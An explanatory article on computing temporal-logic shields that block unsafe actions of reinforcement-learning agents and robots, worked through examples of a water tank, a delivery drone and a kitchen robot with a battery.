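# Temporal-logic shields for reinforcement learning and for robots that follow language instructions

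## What is a shield, and what can a temporal-logic rule say?

A shield is a program that blocks a machine's unsafe actions, or replaces them with safe ones, while the machine runs. An algorithm computes the shield from a safety rule written in a formal language and a model of the machine's environment. Computer scientists built the first shields for digital hardware and soon applied them to reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error and can hurt people or break things in the process. More recently, roboticists have applied related checks to the plans that language models write for robots.

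### The learning loop and the trouble with penalties

In reinforcement learning, an agent (the learning program) interacts with its environment in a loop. At every time step the agent observes the current state and picks an action, then receives a new state and a number called the reward. For a household robot, the state might include its position and the setting of the stove, the action might be "drive one metre forward", and the reward might be a point for reaching the laundry basket. Over many rounds the agent learns a policy, which maps states to actions.

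The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states (one of them the initial state), a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. These probabilities don't depend on earlier states or actions. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses a delivery drone on a grid as its running example. When the drone flies north from one of the cells, it reaches the next cell north with probability p, and with probability 1 − p the wind pushes it diagonally into a building.

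The obvious way to make such an agent careful is to subtract points whenever it does something unsafe. This helps, but the agent has to crash to learn that crashing is penalised. Even after long training it may still act unsafely, because it maximises total reward and other rewards can outweigh a penalty. Suppose a short cut past a building earns one extra point per flight and ends in a crash one time in a hundred. A penalty of 50 points subtracts only half a point per flight on average, so the best policy takes the short cut. A penalty of 200 would reverse that, but somebody has to guess the figure beforehand, and large penalties can spoil the learning. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) had a simulated robot visit the coloured regions of a 9-by-9 grid in a fixed order without hitting walls or lingering on bombs. The unshielded agent with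 large penalties never reached the maximum reward, while a shielded agent and an unshielded agent without large penalties both did.

The same researchers trained a simulated car to drive around a block. Every crash brought a penalty and a restart, and the unshielded car was still crashing when the simulation ended. Könighofer and colleagues report a milder case, in which a penalised drone eventually learned to avoid a second drone, but only after many collisions during training. The shielded agents never crashed in either experiment. That is roughly what the theory predicts, because these small simulated worlds suit a finite model well, so the penalised agents' crashes are the more informative result.

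### Propositions, traces and operators

A shield needs a rule with exactly one meaning. Take an instruction that any household might give: never leave the kitchen while the stove is on. To make it precise, an engineer first picks atomic propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each moment. Two are enough here, stove_on and in_kitchen. A run of the robot then produces a trace, the sequence of these truth values (and of the robot's actions) step after step. Here are two, leaving out the actions and assuming that the last column repeats for ever:

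| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A: stove_on | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Trace A: in_kitchen | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Trace B: stove_on | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Trace B: in_kitchen | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for checking programs, is a language for rules about such traces. It takes "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→) from ordinary logic and adds operators for time. The kitchen rule becomes:

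G(stove_on → in_kitchen)

The part of the rule in brackets is a claim about a single moment, and it fails only when the stove is on and the robot is outside the kitchen. The operator G ("always", or "globally") requires the claim to hold at every step of the trace. Trace A satisfies the rule because the robot is in the kitchen at both steps when the stove is on and leaves only after the stove is off. Trace B breaks the rule at step 2, and the robot's return at step 3 does not undo the violation.

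The operator X ("next") looks one step ahead, so X in_kitchen holds now if the robot is in the kitchen at the next step. F ("eventually") means that something holds now or at some later step, so F ¬stove_on holds if the stove is off now or later. U ("until") joins two claims. The formula in_kitchen U ¬stove_on holds if the stove is off now or at some later step and the robot is in the kitchen at every step before that. The everyday English "until" is weaker, since "Don't open the oven until you have your gloves on" doesn't require you to put gloves on. For such sentences logicians use weak until, W, which doesn't require the second claim ever to come true.

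A formula can nest one operator inside another. Alshiekh and colleagues build the formula G(r ∨ X g), which holds if at every position of the trace either r is true or g is true one step later. A rule of the same form, G(¬smoke ∨ X alarm), requires that whenever there is smoke, the alarm sounds one step later.

Even the short kitchen formula doesn't quite match the sentence it came from. If a child switches the stove on while the robot is vacuuming the hall, the trace violates the formula because stove_on is true and in_kitchen is false, even though the robot hasn't left the kitchen with the stove on. A closer rendering would be G((in_kitchen ∧ stove_on) → X(in_kitchen ∨ ¬stove_on)). This version requires that whenever the robot is in the kitchen with the stove on, one step later either the robot is still there or the stove is off. A household could want either version. The short one makes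 the robot responsible for the stove wherever the robot is, and if other people can turn the knob at any moment, the robot can be sure of following the rule only by always staying in the kitchen.

### Safety and liveness

Both versions are safety properties. In the formal definition that Alshiekh and colleagues use, every trace that breaks a safety property has a finite prefix that no continuation can repair. The first three columns of Trace B are such a prefix.

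The rule "whenever the stove is on, somebody eventually turns it off", or G(stove_on → F ¬stove_on), is a liveness property, meaning it requires something to happen at some point. No finite piece of a trace can show a violation, because somebody could still turn the stove off later. Adding a deadline turns the rule into a safety property. "Turn the stove off within thirty minutes" has been violated if the stove is still on in the thirty-first minute. Könighofer and colleagues make the same distinction for their drone, classing "reach the target within thirty minutes" as safety and "reach the target eventually" as liveness.

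Shields are mostly used for safety properties because a shield can enforce a safety rule just by preventing things. A liveness rule may require the shield to make something happen, and it is unclear when the shield should act. If it sends the robot to the stove now, it may be interfering needlessly, since the robot might have gone there by itself a minute later. Könighofer and colleagues describe a partial solution in which the shield only keeps the agent out of states from which the goal has become impossible, such as a drone having too little battery left to reach its destination, and leaves the rest to the agent. This works only under assumptions about the agent, for instance that it keeps trying every action the shield allows. In the stove example, the household probably meant a deadline anyway.

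### Rules that need memory

A program can check the short kitchen rule from two truth values at each step, with no knowledge of the past. Many other sensible rules depend on what happened earlier. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, the inflow valve of a hot-water tank must keep its setting for at least three seconds after every switch, to limit wear. The controller may therefore close the valve only if it opened it at least three seconds ago.

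A safety automaton is a finite-state machine that reads the trace one step at a time and moves between states. Its current state records everything about the past that matters to the rule. One state is an error state, and a trace satisfies the rule if the automaton never enters it. Formally, the automaton is a tuple (Q, q₀, Σ, δ, F), where Q is the set of states, q₀ is the starting state, Σ is the set of possible readings, δ is the function that gives the next state for each state and reading, and F is the set of safe states (unrelated to the operator F). A known procedure tests whether an LTL formula expresses a safety property and, if it does, builds the automaton.

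A rule might require a robot that has touched raw meat to wash its gripper before it touches salad. The rule's automaton has two safe states, Clean and Soiled, and starts in Clean. Touching raw meat leads to Soiled, washing leads back to Clean, and touching salad in Soiled leads to an error state that has no way out. Any other reading leaves the state unchanged. Because touching salad breaks the rule only in Soiled, checking the current reading alone could not enforce the rule.

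*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015), which introduced shields, has a slightly bigger automaton. A traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road must follow three rules. The two roads never have green together, both lights are red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green never passes from one road to the other without both lights being red in between. A plain truth table covers the first two rules. The third needs the states H (highway green), F (farm road green) and B (both red), plus an error state. From B, either road may turn green or both may stay red. From H, the highway may stay green or both lights may be red, which leads to B, but switching directly to green for the farm road leads to the error state. The same transitions apply from F with the roads swapped. When an emergency vehicle approaches, the only permitted output in every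 state is red for both roads.

### From supervisors to shields

The idea of a separate program that forbids some moves and allows the rest comes from control engineering. In *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987), Ramadge and Wonham modeled a controlled process as a generator of strings of events. They described a controller, which they named a supervisor, that keeps those strings within a legal set. Their later survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, gives the example of a machine that is idle, working or down, with events that move it between these states. The theory divides events into controllable ones, such as starting work, which the supervisor can disable, and uncontrollable ones, such as a breakdown, which it can't disable and must account for.

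Ramadge and Wonham looked for the supervisor that forbids as little as possible, because one that disables every controllable event would often satisfy the specification but be useless. They proved that, under their assumptions, a unique least restrictive supervisor exists. *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018) reports that colleagues' reactions to the proposal ranged from indifference to hostility. One anonymous reviewer wrote that finite automata "have no place in control engineering", and only the third journal accepted the paper.

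Bloem and colleagues reached a similar arrangement in 2015 while working on a different problem. Hardware designs had become too complex for engineers to prove correct, and generating a correct design automatically requires a complete specification, which can be as hard to write as the design itself. So they proposed leaving the design unchanged, specifying only a few critical rules, and attaching a small circuit that corrects the output when it would otherwise lead to a violation. Earlier enforcement methods halted the program, inserted or suppressed actions, or buffered actions until they had proved harmless. These methods don't suit a traffic light, which has to show a signal at every time step. Bloem and colleagues also required minimum interference, because a circuit that always showed red to both roads would satisfy all three traffic rules but never let a car cross.

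Alshiekh and colleagues extended shields to learning agents in an August 2017 preprint, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2018 (Könighofer 2019, *Shield Synthesis for AI*). The traffic rules concern lights that the shield sets itself, with the emergency signal as an outside input that may change at any moment. Rules about crashes or water levels concern things that the agent affects only indirectly, through the environment, so the new shields also needed an abstraction, a simplified finite model that allows everything the real environment can do. Such a shield can be built without knowing how the learning algorithm works, and it can either restrict the agent's choice beforehand or correct it afterwards.

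The abstraction also separates a shield from a monitor. A monitor can follow the trace with the safety automaton alone and report when the automaton enters the error state. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. The monitor reports no violation until the car goes over the edge, although braking may have become useless several seconds earlier. A shield combines the automaton with the abstraction and solves a kind of game against the environment to find, in advance, the states from which a violation can no longer be avoided. It then blocks the actions that could lead to those states, so the car has to slow down while braking can still keep it from going over.

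A reward penalty differs from both because it changes what the agent learns to prefer but leaves every action available. A shield removes actions from the first training step onward, regardless of what the agent has learned, but its guarantee depends on the model being accurate. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can rule out every state that the model marks as a collision but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. If the robot's vision system misclassifies a lit burner as cold, stove_on is false in the shield's input, and the shield will let the robot leave the kitchen.

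## How is a shield computed from a rule?

To compute a shield, an algorithm turns the rule and the abstraction into a game on a finite graph and solves it. Alshiekh and colleagues demonstrate the steps on the hot-water tank with the slow valve, an example simple enough to check by hand.

### Two automata for a water tank

The tank holds 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out every second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the inflow valve is open. A learning program opens and closes the valve and tries to save energy. The heater's consumption depends on the water level in a way that the engineers don't know, which is why they want a learner at all. The rule, which they do know, has four parts:

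G(level > 0)

G(level < 100)

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

The first two parts forbid running dry and overflowing. If the valve is open now and closed one second from now, the third part requires it to be closed two and three seconds from now as well, so every closure lasts at least three seconds. The fourth part sets the same minimum for openings.

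Besides the level, the safety automaton for this formula has to track the valve's setting and the time since the last switch, because these determine whether another switch is legal. The valve is open or closed, and it last switched one, two, or at least three seconds ago, which gives six combinations. An illegal switch, an empty tank, or an overflowing tank leads to the error state.

The abstraction is also an automaton, and it describes how the water level can change. At each step it reads the observed level and the valve action, and it enters its own error state if the level changes in a way that the flow limits exclude, for instance if the water rises while the valve is closed. Reaching this state means that the engineers' model of the tank was wrong, whereas reaching the safety automaton's error state means that the controller has broken the rule.

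Let M be the Markov decision process that describes the real environment, and let f be the labelling function, which gives each state of M a label from a finite set L (here, the water level). An automaton is an abstraction of M if it stays in its safe states on every trace that M can produce, whatever actions the agent takes. It may also allow behaviour that never occurs in the real tank. The abstraction contains no probabilities, so the engineers only need to know what is possible, and it can be finite even when M has infinitely many states. Finding such a model is harder for a robot that moves through a continuous world.

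### The product game

The algorithm now runs the two automata side by side and treats the result as a game between the system, meaning the controller together with its shield, and the environment. It models the environment as an opponent because a strategy that works against the worst possible sequence of water flows also works against any other sequence.

A position in the game is a pair (q, q_M), where q is a state of the safety automaton and q_M is a state of the abstraction. In every round the environment picks an observation l from L, the system picks an action a from the action set A, and both automata read the pair (l, a):

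δ((q, q_M), l, a) = (δ(q, (l, a)), δ_M(q_M, (l, a)))

The system wins if the game stays in the safe positions for ever. Write Q and Q_M for the two sets of automaton states, and F and F_M for the safe states among them. The safe positions of the game are then

F^g = (F × Q_M) ∪ (Q × (Q_M \ F_M))

The first half of the formula covers the positions in which the controller has kept the rule. The second half covers those in which the environment has done something that the abstraction excludes. The second group counts as safe even if the rule has been broken, because the system only has to succeed in environments that match the model. Otherwise, the environment could win with an excluded move, such as pouring fifty litres into the tank in one second, and no controller could prevent it.

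The remaining set, (Q \ F) × F_M, contains the positions in which the controller has broken the rule although the environment behaved as modelled. Alshiekh and colleagues merge these into a single error state, and merge all positions in which the environment has deviated from the model into a "paradise state", from which the system always wins. (When describing this step, they name F × Q_M as the error positions, which contradicts their formula and is presumably a slip.) The resulting game has 602 states, about what one would expect from six valve situations and roughly a hundred water levels.

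### Working backwards from the violations

A state can satisfy the rule even when the system can no longer guarantee that the rule will hold later. Bloem and colleagues give a small example, an automaton with two safe states, r₀ and r₁, and one error state. In r₀ the system can choose an output that keeps the automaton there. In r₁ the input alone determines whether the automaton enters the error state, and a shield can change outputs but not inputs. The shield therefore has to act in r₀, before the rule is broken, to keep the automaton out of r₁.

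The algorithm finds all such positions by starting from the violations and working backwards. Let G be the set of all positions. The starting set D₀ contains the violations, and each pass enlarges it:

D₀ = G \ F^g

Dᵢ₊₁ = Dᵢ ∪ {g ∈ G | for some l, every action a has δ(g, l, a) ∈ Dᵢ}

Each pass adds every position in which the environment can make an observation that leaves the system with only bad actions. The algorithm stops when a pass adds nothing new. The set is then a fixpoint, which the algorithm must reach because the graph is finite. The positions outside this set form the winning region W.

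Könighofer and colleagues use "unsafe" for the violations and "dangerous" for the positions that the passes add. On their drone grid, the first pass adds a cell beside a building because the wind can push the drone into the wall whether it flies north or east. The second and third passes add cells from which the wind can force a crash within two or three steps.

The number of dangerous positions depends on the problem. The traffic lights at the farm road have none, as Bloem and colleagues note, because the controller can always switch both lights to red. Moving vehicles can have many dangerous positions. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) consider a car on a row of cells between two walls, with limits on its speed and acceleration. Suppose the car covered four cells in the last step and can change its speed by at most one cell per step. It will travel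 at least 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 more cells before it stops, so it will hit the wall if the wall is six cells ahead or closer, even though a parked car could stay in the same cell indefinitely.

For each position, the algorithm keeps a list of the actions it has not ruled out. When a position has no actions left, the algorithm goes to its predecessors and removes every action that could lead there, which may leave some of those predecessors without actions too. It processes each edge at most once, so a game with n positions and m edges takes O(n + m) time, which is linear in the size of the graph. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (2019) gives the same bound, and O(n · m) for Büchi games, in which the system must visit certain positions again and again.

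The main difficulty is the size of the graph. Ten rules whose automata have three safe states each can produce 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, even before counting the states of the environment. Keeping track of past positions also enlarges the graph. A limit on acceleration compares three successive positions of the car, so a straightforward game on a road of 100 cells needs a million triples. Cano and colleagues use only the last two positions, which makes 10,000 pairs, and prove that a shorter memory is not enough in general. Könighofer and colleagues advise engineers to leave out everything irrelevant to safety, such as the temperature or the drone's destination, and report that current methods can handle environments with billions of states. The examples of Alshiekh and colleagues are far smaller. An ordinary desktop computer produced the tank's shield in less than a second and the shields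 for the 9-by-9 grid and the simulated car in two seconds each.

### Why the valve stays shut above 93 litres

Once the algorithm has W, it can read the shield off directly. In position g with observation l, the allowed actions are

λ(g, l) = {a ∈ A | δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}

At runtime the shield only tracks the game's current position and looks up this set, because the planning was done when W was computed. A shield that corrects the learner's choice instead of restricting it in advance uses the same W and picks a replacement from the same set.

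For the tank, the shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds. In the worst case, 2 litres flow in during each of those seconds and nothing flows out, which adds 6 litres. A tank at 93 litres therefore reaches at most 99 before the controller can close the valve, but a tank at 94 could reach 100, which breaks the rule.

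The lower limit follows in the same way. A closed valve has to stay closed for three seconds, during which up to 3 litres can flow out. Closing the valve is therefore acceptable at 4 litres, since at least 1 litre remains, but not at 3. Once the valve is open again, the level can't fall, because at least as much water flows in as flows out.

These limits apply only to switching. At 97 litres, a valve that has already been open for three seconds may stay open for another second, because the water will reach at most 99 litres and the controller can then close the valve. The shield therefore lets this valve stay open at 97 litres but wouldn't let a closed one open. A single cut-off level couldn't express this difference, so the game's positions have to include the valve's recent history.

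The shield guards against the worst flows that the abstraction allows, even if they rarely occur. Alshiekh and colleagues show part of the game in which closing the valve could let the tank run dry. Closing it would do no harm if the level held steady for a second, but the shield blocks the action because the model also allows the level to fall.

### A kitchen robot with a battery

The same calculation gives a less obvious answer for a household robot. Suppose the robot must follow the kitchen rule G(stove_on → in_kitchen) and keep its battery charge at 1 unit or more. Every step uses one unit, whether the robot moves, turns the stove knob or waits, except that a step spent charging fills the battery. The charger is outside the kitchen, one move away. Nobody else touches the stove. The knob always works when the robot turns the stove on, but it can fail up to twice in a row when the robot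 turns the stove off.

In this game it is easier to let the robot move first and the environment reply, as Könighofer and colleagues do for their drone. The violations are the positions with charge 0 and the positions with the stove on and the robot outside the kitchen. The backward passes then go as follows:

- The first pass adds every kitchen position with charge 1, because any step from there uses up the last unit.
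- The second pass adds the kitchen positions with charge 2 and the stove on. The robot may not leave, and even a successful turn of the knob strands it in the kitchen with 1 unit.
- The third pass adds charge 3 with the stove on, unless the knob has just failed twice and is therefore certain to work next time.
- The fourth pass adds charge 4 with the stove on and no failure so far.

A fifth pass adds nothing, so the winning region is complete. The lowest winning charges are:

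| Position of the robot | Lowest charge in the winning region |
|---|---|
| At the charger, stove off | 1 |
| In the kitchen, stove off | 2 |
| In the kitchen, stove on, knob has failed twice in a row | 3 |
| In the kitchen, stove on, knob has failed once | 4 |
| In the kitchen, stove on, knob has not failed yet | 5 |

Turning the stove on uses one unit and must leave the robot with at least 5, so the shield blocks "turn on" when the robot has fewer than 6. Counting forwards confirms this minimum. A robot that starts with 6 units has 5 after turning the stove on, 4 and 3 after two failed attempts to turn it off, 2 after the successful attempt, and 1 when it reaches the charger.

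A program that checked only the next step would allow "turn on" with 2 units. One step later the robot is in the kitchen with the stove on and 1 unit left. Both rules still hold, but the robot can no longer avoid breaking one. If it stays, the battery runs out, and if it leaves, it arrives at the charger with an empty battery and the stove burning. Starting with 3 units is also too few, even if the knob works the first time. With 4 units the robot can reach the charger safely if the knob works the first time, and with 5 it can do so even if the knob fails once.

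The shield also restricts other actions. With the stove on and no failures yet, the robot may keep cooking until 5 units of charge remain, at which point the shield allows it only to turn the stove off. At the charger, the shield keeps the robot from setting off for the kitchen with fewer than 3 units, because it would arrive without enough charge to get back. These limits follow from the two rules and the model, and no engineer wrote them down.

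They also change with the model. With 5 units, only two failures in a row could cause a violation. If the knob fails once in a hundred attempts, independently each time, two in a row happen about once in ten thousand tries, a risk many households would accept. A shield computed from a game still blocks the action, because it treats every possible event as if it will happen. Könighofer and colleagues concede that this can be overly conservative, and the usual remedy is a shield that works with probabilities. The limit of two failures matters even more, because if the engineer knows of no limit and lets the knob fail any number of times in the model, no charge is high enough and the shield never allows the robot to turn on the stove.

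### What the proofs assume

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield is correct, always offers at least one action, and interferes as little as possible.

The proof of correctness uses induction on the steps of a run. The run starts in W, and the shield allows only actions that keep it in W, so it never leaves. Every position in W is also in F^g, so at each step either the safety automaton is in a safe state or the abstraction is in its error state. If the real environment matches the abstraction, the abstraction never enters its error state, so the safety automaton stays in a safe state and the controller never breaks the rule.

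This argument requires a starting position inside W, correct labels and a valid abstraction. If the start is outside W, the rules are unrealizable for this model and no shield exists. If the abstraction fails, for example because a burst pipe pours 10 litres into the tank in one second, the game moves to the paradise state, where the system has won by definition. By the formula for λ, the shield then allows every action from that point on. Bloem and colleagues treat broken assumptions the same way in their hardware shields, because it gives the algorithm more freedom and makes the circuits smaller. In a physical machine, an engineer would do better to treat the first observation that contradicts the model as an alarm and switch to a fallback, such as braking.

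The shield never runs out of allowed actions because of how W is defined. If some observation left a position in W without any action leading back into W, a backward pass would have removed that position. The proof assumes that the machine can carry out each action in the model when the shield requires it. It also doesn't guarantee progress on the task. For example, a robot told to cook could stay at its charger forever without running out of allowed actions.

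To prove minimal interference, Alshiekh and colleagues show that any less restrictive shield would be unsafe. Suppose the shield blocks an action a after some history. They construct a second environment M′ that is consistent with the abstraction and the history, and in which every next step the abstraction allows has positive probability. Because a leads out of W, the environment can force a violation in finitely many steps, so in M′ a violation has positive probability whatever the learner does afterwards. A shield that allowed a would therefore be unsafe in M′. Given the abstraction and the history, M′ could be the real environment, so the shield had to block a.

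The shield's interference is therefore minimal only for a given abstraction and only if no risk is acceptable. If at least half a litre per second always flows out of the tank, opening the valve at 94 litres is harmless, because the level can rise by at most 4.5 litres in three seconds. The shield still blocks this action because the abstraction allows an outflow of zero. An engineer who measures the outflow and tightens the abstraction to match gets a more permissive shield from the same rule.

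The doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) makes minimal interference more precise. It defines a shield's interference set for a given agent as the situations in which the shield rules out or replaces an action the agent might have taken. A shield that changes nothing has an empty interference set but is usually incorrect, while one that ignores the agent, like the circuit that always shows red, is correct but may interfere all the time. The thesis calls a correct shield minimally correct if, for every agent, its interference set is contained in that of every other correct shield. It proves that the shield read off from W is minimally correct if the system can win the safety game, and that such a shield never interferes with an agent that already follows the rule in every environment the model allows.

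This result relies on the rule being a safety property. Suppose a machine has two actions, a and b, and the rule is that it must choose a at least once. If an agent always chooses b, a correct shield must replace b with a at some step k. But another agent might choose b through step k and a afterwards. The shield would interfere at step k even though this agent would have followed the rule without help. The same argument works for every k, so no minimally correct shield exists.

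Even for safety rules, the definition gives every intervention the same weight. Refusing to let the robot cook dinner counts as much as making it turn off the stove one step early. Where such differences matter, the thesis suggests giving interventions different weights, then looking for the correct shield with the lowest total weight.

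## Should a shield act before or after the learner chooses?

The winning region determines which actions are safe, but an engineer must still decide where to put the shield in the learning loop. A pre-emptive shield limits the agent to safe actions before it chooses, while a post-posed shield checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. Both come from the same winning strategy, as Cano and colleagues note, but the shield's position affects which actions the learner tries and what it learns from the results.

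### Masking and replacing, step by step

Suppose the kitchen robot from the earlier example is in the kitchen with 5 units of charge and the stove off. It can wait, leave for the charger or turn on the stove. Turning on the stove requires 6 units, so only waiting and leaving are safe.

With a pre-emptive shield, each time step runs as follows:

1. The shield reads the current label (charge, location and stove setting) and lists the safe actions, "wait" and "leave".
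2. The agent picks an action from the list.
3. The environment carries out the action and returns the next state and a reward.
4. The shield updates its own state from the label and the chosen action.

With a post-posed shield, the agent chooses first:

1. The agent picks any action, say "turn on".
2. The shield checks whether the action keeps the game in the winning region W. If it does, the shield passes it on unchanged. Here it doesn't, so the shield substitutes a safe action, say "wait".
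3. The environment carries out "wait" and returns the next state and a reward.
4. The agent receives the reward and the name of the executed action, and the shield updates its own state from the executed action.

In position g with label l, the post-posed shield of Alshiekh and colleagues outputs

σ(g, l, a) = a if δ(g, l, a) ∈ W, and a′ otherwise,

where a′ is an arbitrary but fixed action that stays in W. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, leave this choice to the engineer. The replacement could be a standard action such as braking, the least risky action available, or the safe action that the learner values most.

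The two shields lead the agent to explore differently. Suppose the robot's policy gives "turn on" a probability of 50%, "wait" 30% and "leave" 20%. A mask sets the probability of "turn on" to zero and scales up the others, so the robot waits 60% of the time and leaves 40%. A post-posed shield that always substitutes "wait" makes the robot wait 80% of the time and leave 20%, so it learns about leaving half as fast.

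A pre-emptive shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a mask. Könighofer and colleagues note that two widely used algorithms have such versions: proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, and deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network to estimate each action's value. In Q-learning the mask also has to enter the update. The algorithm keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it corrects the estimate in proportion to

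r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where r is the reward and s′ the next state. The maximum should cover only the actions a′ that the shield allows in s′. Otherwise, an overly high estimate for "turn on" at 5 units would make the states leading there look better than they are, and the robot could never correct the estimate because it never gets to take the action. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) uses this restricted update for a simulated flight controller.

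A post-posed shield works with any learning algorithm, and the agent needs no information about the shield. However, Pranger and Könighofer warn that the shield's corrections can bias what the agent learns.

### Who gets the reward after a replacement?

When the robot proposes "turn on" and the shield makes it wait, the reward it receives is for waiting. Alshiekh and colleagues use that reward to update the agent's estimate for the executed action, and they describe two ways to treat the proposed action.

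The agent can record a negative reward for the proposed action, "turn on". It then learns that turning on the stove at 5 units is a bad idea without ever having done it. Alternatively, the agent can assign "turn on" the reward that waiting earned. The two actions then look equally good, and the agent has no reason to stop proposing "turn on".

Under either scheme, the shield has to stay on after training. A learner that gets credit for the shield's corrections may end up with a policy that proposes many unsafe actions and is safe only because the shield replaces them. Punishment makes unsafe proposals rarer, but Alshiekh and colleagues note that the final policy may still make some. A pre-emptive shield should also stay on, because an agent that has never taken the blocked actions has learned nothing about them from experience, so its behaviour without the shield is unpredictable.

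In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) later compared ways of recording actions that the shield corrects. They trained agents to balance a simulated pendulum and to stabilise a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, using five learning setups with ten random seeds each. On the quadrotor, the best method recorded the proposed action with the reward actually received minus a penalty for needing correction, and a constant penalty was enough. This method produced the highest rewards and the fewest interventions, and did better than the average of the unshielded learners.

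Recording the executed action instead gave mixed results. It helped when the shield replaced an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, but hurt when the shield substituted a random safe action. The harm was clearest with PPO, an on-policy algorithm, which is designed to learn from actions chosen by its current policy. That policy might hardly ever choose the shield's random action. Off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning can learn from actions chosen in other ways. Könighofer and colleagues advise tying the reward to the shield's action, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly advises training the part of the learner that estimates values on the executed action. This advice is sound for off-policy learners but may not suit on-policy ones. Krasowski and colleagues recommend the penalty whenever it is possible.

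*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) explains why a penalty helps. It studies shields that project an unsafe action, which means replacing it with the closest safe one. If the safe speed limit is 1 metre per second, proposals of 1.1 and 3 both become 1 and earn the same reward. The learner can't tell from the reward that one proposal was nearly right and the other far off, a problem the researchers call action aliasing. A penalty that grows with the size of the correction gives the proposal that was further off a lower reward.

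They also compare two ways to build the correction into training. The correction can be part of the environment, as in the loop above, or the last layer of the policy. In the second design, the learning algorithm can compute how the executed action changes with the proposed one. They prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable values are the same in both designs. Aliasing does more harm in the second design, because the computed effect of changing the proposal from 3 to 2.9 is exactly zero. With a suitable extra penalty, however, the second design can match or beat the first.

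### Ranked lists of actions

A post-posed shield interferes less if the agent submits a ranked list of actions instead of a single one. In the version by Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield executes the first safe action on the list. If the kitchen robot submits "turn on, leave, wait" and turning on is unsafe, the shield makes it leave. The shield chooses an unlisted action only when every listed action is unsafe.

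Submitting a list of actions to the shield also speeds up learning. If the agent submits three actions and all are unsafe, the agent can update its estimates for all three and for the executed action after a single time step. If the list ranks every action by its estimated value, the result is the same as masking unsafe actions for an agent that always takes its best-valued action, but the learning algorithm doesn't have to be changed to handle a mask.

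### Does the learner still converge?

Some learning algorithms come with a proof that they reach an optimal policy on any MDP, given enough exploration. To show that such proofs survive shielding, Alshiekh and colleagues combine the environment and the shield into one larger process. Its states are pairs (s, q) of an environment state and a shield state. For a pre-emptive shield, the larger process simply lacks the unsafe actions. For a post-posed shield it keeps all of them, but an unsafe action has the effect of its replacement:

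P′((s, q), a) = P(s, σ(q, f(s), a)),

where P gives the probabilities of the next environment state and f is the labelling function. The reward changes in the same way, and the shield's next state follows from its current state, the label and the executed action. The result is an ordinary MDP, so any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs converges on this one too.

The argument requires both the shield and the replacement rule to stay fixed during training, because the transition probabilities of an MDP are constant. The rule may choose at random among the safe actions, but the probabilities may depend only on the current state, the shield's state and the submitted list. *FAITH* (2026) meets the requirement of a fixed shield only temporarily, because its safety filter is also learning. Its training procedure holds the filter fixed during each policy update, so the task policy learns against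 a stable process, but that process changes between updates.

Finally, the learner must observe the shield's state as well as the environment's. In the water tank, whether the valve may open at 50 litres depends on how long ago it closed. If the learner observed only the water level, choosing "open" would sometimes open the valve and sometimes do nothing, and the learner could not predict which. The learner does not need the shield's state if the rule requires no memory and the latest label determines the state of the abstraction, as with a rule against hitting fixed walls.

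This argument rarely helps with deep reinforcement learning, because most algorithms that use neural networks have no general convergence proof to carry over. Even where it applies, the learner converges to the best policy that the shield permits, which could be worse than the best safe policy.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a shield acting after the learner chooses is as good as one acting before if the filter is perfect, meaning it changes an action only when the action could leave the largest set of states in which safety can be maintained. A perfect filter leaves every safe policy unchanged, so training through it can't rule out the best one. Every policy becomes safe when filtered, so none can earn more than the best safe policy. The theorem requires the same filter during training and afterwards, and it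 covers long-run return, not the speed of learning.

A shield built from a coarse abstraction also blocks some harmless actions, so the learner misses any reward they could have brought.

### The first learning experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shielded learning on five small tasks in 2017:

| Task | Safety rule | Learning method | Result with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9-by-9 grid | Don't hit walls or stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row | Q-learning with a table | Faster learning with a ranked list of three actions |
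| Robot on a 15-by-9 grid | Don't hit walls or the opponent circling the centre | Q-learning with a table | Optimal path only with a ranked list of three and no penalties |
| Car driving around a block | Don't hit walls | Deep Q-network | Faster learning and no crashes |
| Seaquest, an Atari submarine game | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not while there is enough oxygen and no rescued diver on board | Deep Q-network | Same score and no violations |
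| Water tank | Keep the level within limits and each valve setting for three seconds | Q-learning and SARSA, a related method | Same optimal policy, reached sooner |

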